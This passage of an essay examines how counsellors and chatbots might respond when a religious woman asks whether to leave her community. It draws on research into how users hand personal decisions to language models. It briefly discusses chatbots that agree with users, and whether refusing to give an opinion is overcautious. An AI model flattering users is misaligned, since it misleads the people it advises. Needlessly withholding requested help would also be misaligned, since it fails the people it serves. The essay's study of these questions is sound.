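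This openness has firm limits. The task force treats same-sex attraction as a normal variation and tells therapists to reduce the stigma around it. It also rejects the argument that offering to change a client's orientation respects his self-determination, because the treatment lacks evidence that it works and may hurt him. In *APA sexual orientation task force report*, an analysis on his blog, Throckmorton expected that the task force's negative view of such treatment might trouble some evangelicals, though he found much in its report that clarified the field.

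A counsellor could divide Dana's case similarly, being firm about facts and harm but leaving how she lives up to her. He shouldn't promise that her faith will return if she tries harder, or that she will stop missing home once she has left. Some people in the task force's review said that failing to change when they believed they should have succeeded was a major cause of their distress. The comparison with Dana is loose, because the review doesn't cover lost faith, which sometimes returns. The support for the recommended therapy is also modest. Clients reported that such approaches helped them, and the task force called for further research.

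### People who need to hear that they may leave

One objection to neutrality is that it fails people who don't know they have a choice. If Dana has heard all her life that nobody leaves, asking her "What matters to you?" may be useless, because she takes the community's rule as a fact and thinks she can't leave. A counsellor who says nothing leaves that belief unchallenged. The BACP blogger says that people who have been through coercive groups may also fear punishment and struggle to make decisions independently.

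A counsellor can tell a client that she may leave her religion and still not recommend that she leave. Most countries legally allow adults to leave a religion, but some punish it, so he should know which law applies to her. He can add that she may also stay with her doubts, in case her friends outside the religion have told her that doing so would be dishonest.

Dana hears every week that she may stay, so hearing that she may leave could influence her more than hearing again that she may stay. But withholding the fact that she may leave would be no more neutral than telling her.

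Some people might be too frightened to leave unless somebody tells them to go. Whether a counsellor should do so depends on what they fear. If Dana is afraid of her brother, the exception for danger already covers her. If she is afraid of hell, a counsellor who orders her to leave becomes another authority for her to obey, and a clergyman could order her back the following week. The counsellor would do better to ask what she fears will happen and whether she still believes it. She might say she does, and stay for that reason.

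### Whether membership is a choice at all

A defender of Dana's community could object that a counsellor who writes "stay" and "leave" above two columns turns an obligation into an option, even if the counsellor treats both columns with equal respect. Dana never chose to be her mother's daughter, and her community may teach that she didn't choose to belong to it either.

One reply is that Dana raised the question herself. Even if a duty binds her, she still has to work out what it requires, and nobody else can carry it out for her. Calling the decision hers also does not mean she must make it alone, since autonomy is not the same as independence. If the counsellor handed the decision to her father, the counsellor would be favouring the community's morality instead, so no procedure is neutral between that morality and one that leaves the decision to her.

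The counsellor can at least discuss duty without reducing it to a preference with a weight from 0 to 10. He can ask, "Do you think you'd be bound to stay even if you wanted to go?" If the client says yes, he can ask what binds her, whether it forbids moving to a milder branch, and whether anyone could release her from it. The American Counseling Association's draft also has counsellors explore, with the client's consent, whether relatives or religious leaders could help. Dana, for example, might want to bring her grandmother.

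But the objection is partly right, because the consent rule lets Dana, not her grandmother, make the final decision. If a client asks, the counsellor should admit that his method rests on moral assumptions.

### When Dana asks for an opinion

Suppose Dana has made her lists, talked to her friends and spent a year thinking about whether to leave. She asks, "What would you do?" and gets another question. She could fairly call that evasive. It may also be paternalistic, because the helper assumes she can't hear an opinion without obeying it. The codes don't forbid an answer, since giving an opinion to someone who asks for it is different from imposing one.

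The best reply concerns the position of the person or chatbot she is asking. A friend who says "I'd go" knows her, has to face her afterwards, and is one voice among several. A chatbot knows only what she has typed but may sound more certain than the friend. It also talks to many other people. Suppose 10,000 people like Dana ask the same model, and its opinion moves 3 in every 100 of them towards staying. That makes 300 people, all moved in the same direction. If they had asked many different counsellors, half leaning each way and just as persuasive, about 150 would have moved in each direction. (These figures are invented.)

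Religious users may be especially likely to ask for an opinion. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 and found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from chatbots. Their main explanation was that religious people tend to seek moral advice from many sources. If Dana does this, she may weigh a chatbot's opinion alongside her grandmother's, and refusing to give one would be overcautious. The second explanation was that religious people were more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities, which is a reason to be careful about giving opinions. Most participants were Christians, and each study had only four Jewish participants, so the results may not apply to small, strict communities.

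### Asking a model to decide or to help plan

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people hand personal judgements over to a language model. They divided requests into four tasks, each with one version that hands over the judgement and another that keeps it with the user. Dana's requests might look like this:

| Task | Hands over the judgement | Keeps the judgement |
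|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Does my mother's silence mean she's given up on me?" | "What are a few things her silence could mean?" |
| Judging | "Am I a coward for staying?" | "How might different people see my staying?" |
| Choosing | "Should I leave?" | "What are my options, and what could follow from each?" |
| Writing | "Write my father a letter about my decision." | "Here's my letter. Can you make it gentler?" |

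In the third row, the first question treats the model as a "decision-maker" and the second treats it as a "strategist", which sets out options without choosing. A strategist can still steer Dana's decision. The question "What are my options for moving out?" lets her choose a flat but already assumes that she is leaving.

The researchers used a language model to sort more than 68,000 prompts from two public collections, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human experts. When people wanted to understand or judge something, they left the judgement to the AI more than 90% of the time. When they were choosing what to do, they asked it to decide about 45% of the time and asked for options the rest of the time.

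They also analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 Americans donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories, covering December 2022 to August 2026. Over that time, requests for a decision grew as a share of the donors' personal questions, and requests for options shrank. The change could partly reflect newer models or a different mix of active users. The donors were also unusual, because they already used chatbots for personal matters and were willing to share the records.

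Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent use of AI. As a group, they ranked asking it for decisions fourth among their uses, but it was their most frequent. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said the amount was about right and four wanted to use it more. One donor wrote that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." Dana might do the same after a quarrel with her father.

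### What leads people to hand over a decision

Cheng and colleagues examined two possible causes. In the first experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision about work or relationships with a language model. The researchers told some people that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another participant. They also analysed an earlier three-week study in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or did neither.

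| Experiment | Condition | Messages that handed over judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Partner introduced as AI | 20.0% |
| | Partner introduced as a person | 11.1% |
| Three weeks | Agreeing chatbot | 5.4% |
| | Challenging chatbot | 5.5% |
| | Balanced chatbot | 4.4% |

People seem readier to ask an AI for a verdict than to ask a stranger. But the stranger was a model posing as a person, and it wrote differently from the model presented as an AI, which may explain part of the gap. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to let it make a judgement for them.

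In the three-week study, the differences came to only about one message in 100, but a chatbot that argued with people led them to hand over as much judgement as one that flattered them. If a developer made a model contradict Dana to correct its habit of agreeing with her, she might rely on it just as much.

### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy the researchers tested was a note in the prompt saying that the user wants to figure the matter out themselves. The note consistently reduced the share of replies that supplied an interpretation, a decision or a script. A note saying that the user wanted a quick answer increased it. When models had to infer the user's goal, the three commercial ones inferred that the user wanted a quick answer 49% to 58% of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. Dana can include "I want to work this out for myself" in her own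 prompt.

As a second remedy, the researchers used pairs of replies to train the four open models to prefer the one that left the judgement to the user. This worked about as well as the note, but an automatic quality score fell most for the models that changed most. When 200 people compared replies, they preferred the original ones that gave a judgement, but they chose the retrained model's when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation.

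Neither remedy prevents steering. The researchers count any recommendation as handing down an answer, even one with good evidence behind it, so a bare "Leave" gets the same label as a careful opinion that includes the case against it. A reply that gives only information counts as leaving the judgement to the user, even if it were to give Dana six facts about loneliness after leaving and none about staying. The researchers also didn't follow anyone to see whether the remedies changed a decision.

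### Three ways to answer a direct request

A developer could choose among three policies for Dana's question. Nobody has compared them directly, so the evidence for each is indirect.

| Policy | What Dana might read | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decline and help her think | "I won't choose for you, but we can look at what each option would involve." | 22 of the 52 donors leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion. The 200 raters thought such replies better for independent thinking but liked them less. |
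| Give a labelled opinion with the opposing case | "My opinion, from your side of the story only, is to wait until you have savings. Someone else could say that another year of pretending costs you more." | 24 donors wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgement. No study tested the label or the opposing case. |
| Ask first, then answer | "Before I answer, have you somewhere to live, and is there anything you'd refuse to give up?" | The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which lowered their quality scores. No study tested questions followed by an opinion. |

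The remaining six donors leaned towards being told what to do. All 52 were describing personal questions in general, so we can't infer how many people in Dana's position would want a verdict.

Declining to tell Dana whether to leave suits a first request, and it resembles OpenAI's August 2025 rule. It becomes hard to defend once Dana has thought the decision through and asks again. Declining also doesn't remove the model's leaning toward staying or leaving.

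If the model labels its opinion as an opinion, Dana can at least see which way it leans and argue with it. The label may do little, however, if she regards the model as an authority. Giving a weak case for the other side would be worse than giving none, because it would make the opinion look fair. The model should also say which fact would change its advice. If it suggests waiting until she has savings and she already has them, she can see that its reason doesn't apply to her.

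When someone sincerely and repeatedly asks for the model's opinion, the most reasonable policy seems to be to ask a few questions about their circumstances and limits, then give an opinion and label it as one. The model shouldn't ask which way they are leaning before it answers, because it may then just agree with them.

Dana can also learn from the model's answer without following it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected what they already preferred. If the model suggests staying and she feels disappointed, or suggests leaving and she starts defending her family, she has learned something about her own preference that the model's reasons didn't include. A coin toss would be a cleaner test, because the coin can't have picked up her preference from the conversation. Her reaction may only reflect her mood that evening, so it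 would help to repeat the toss when she is in a different mood.
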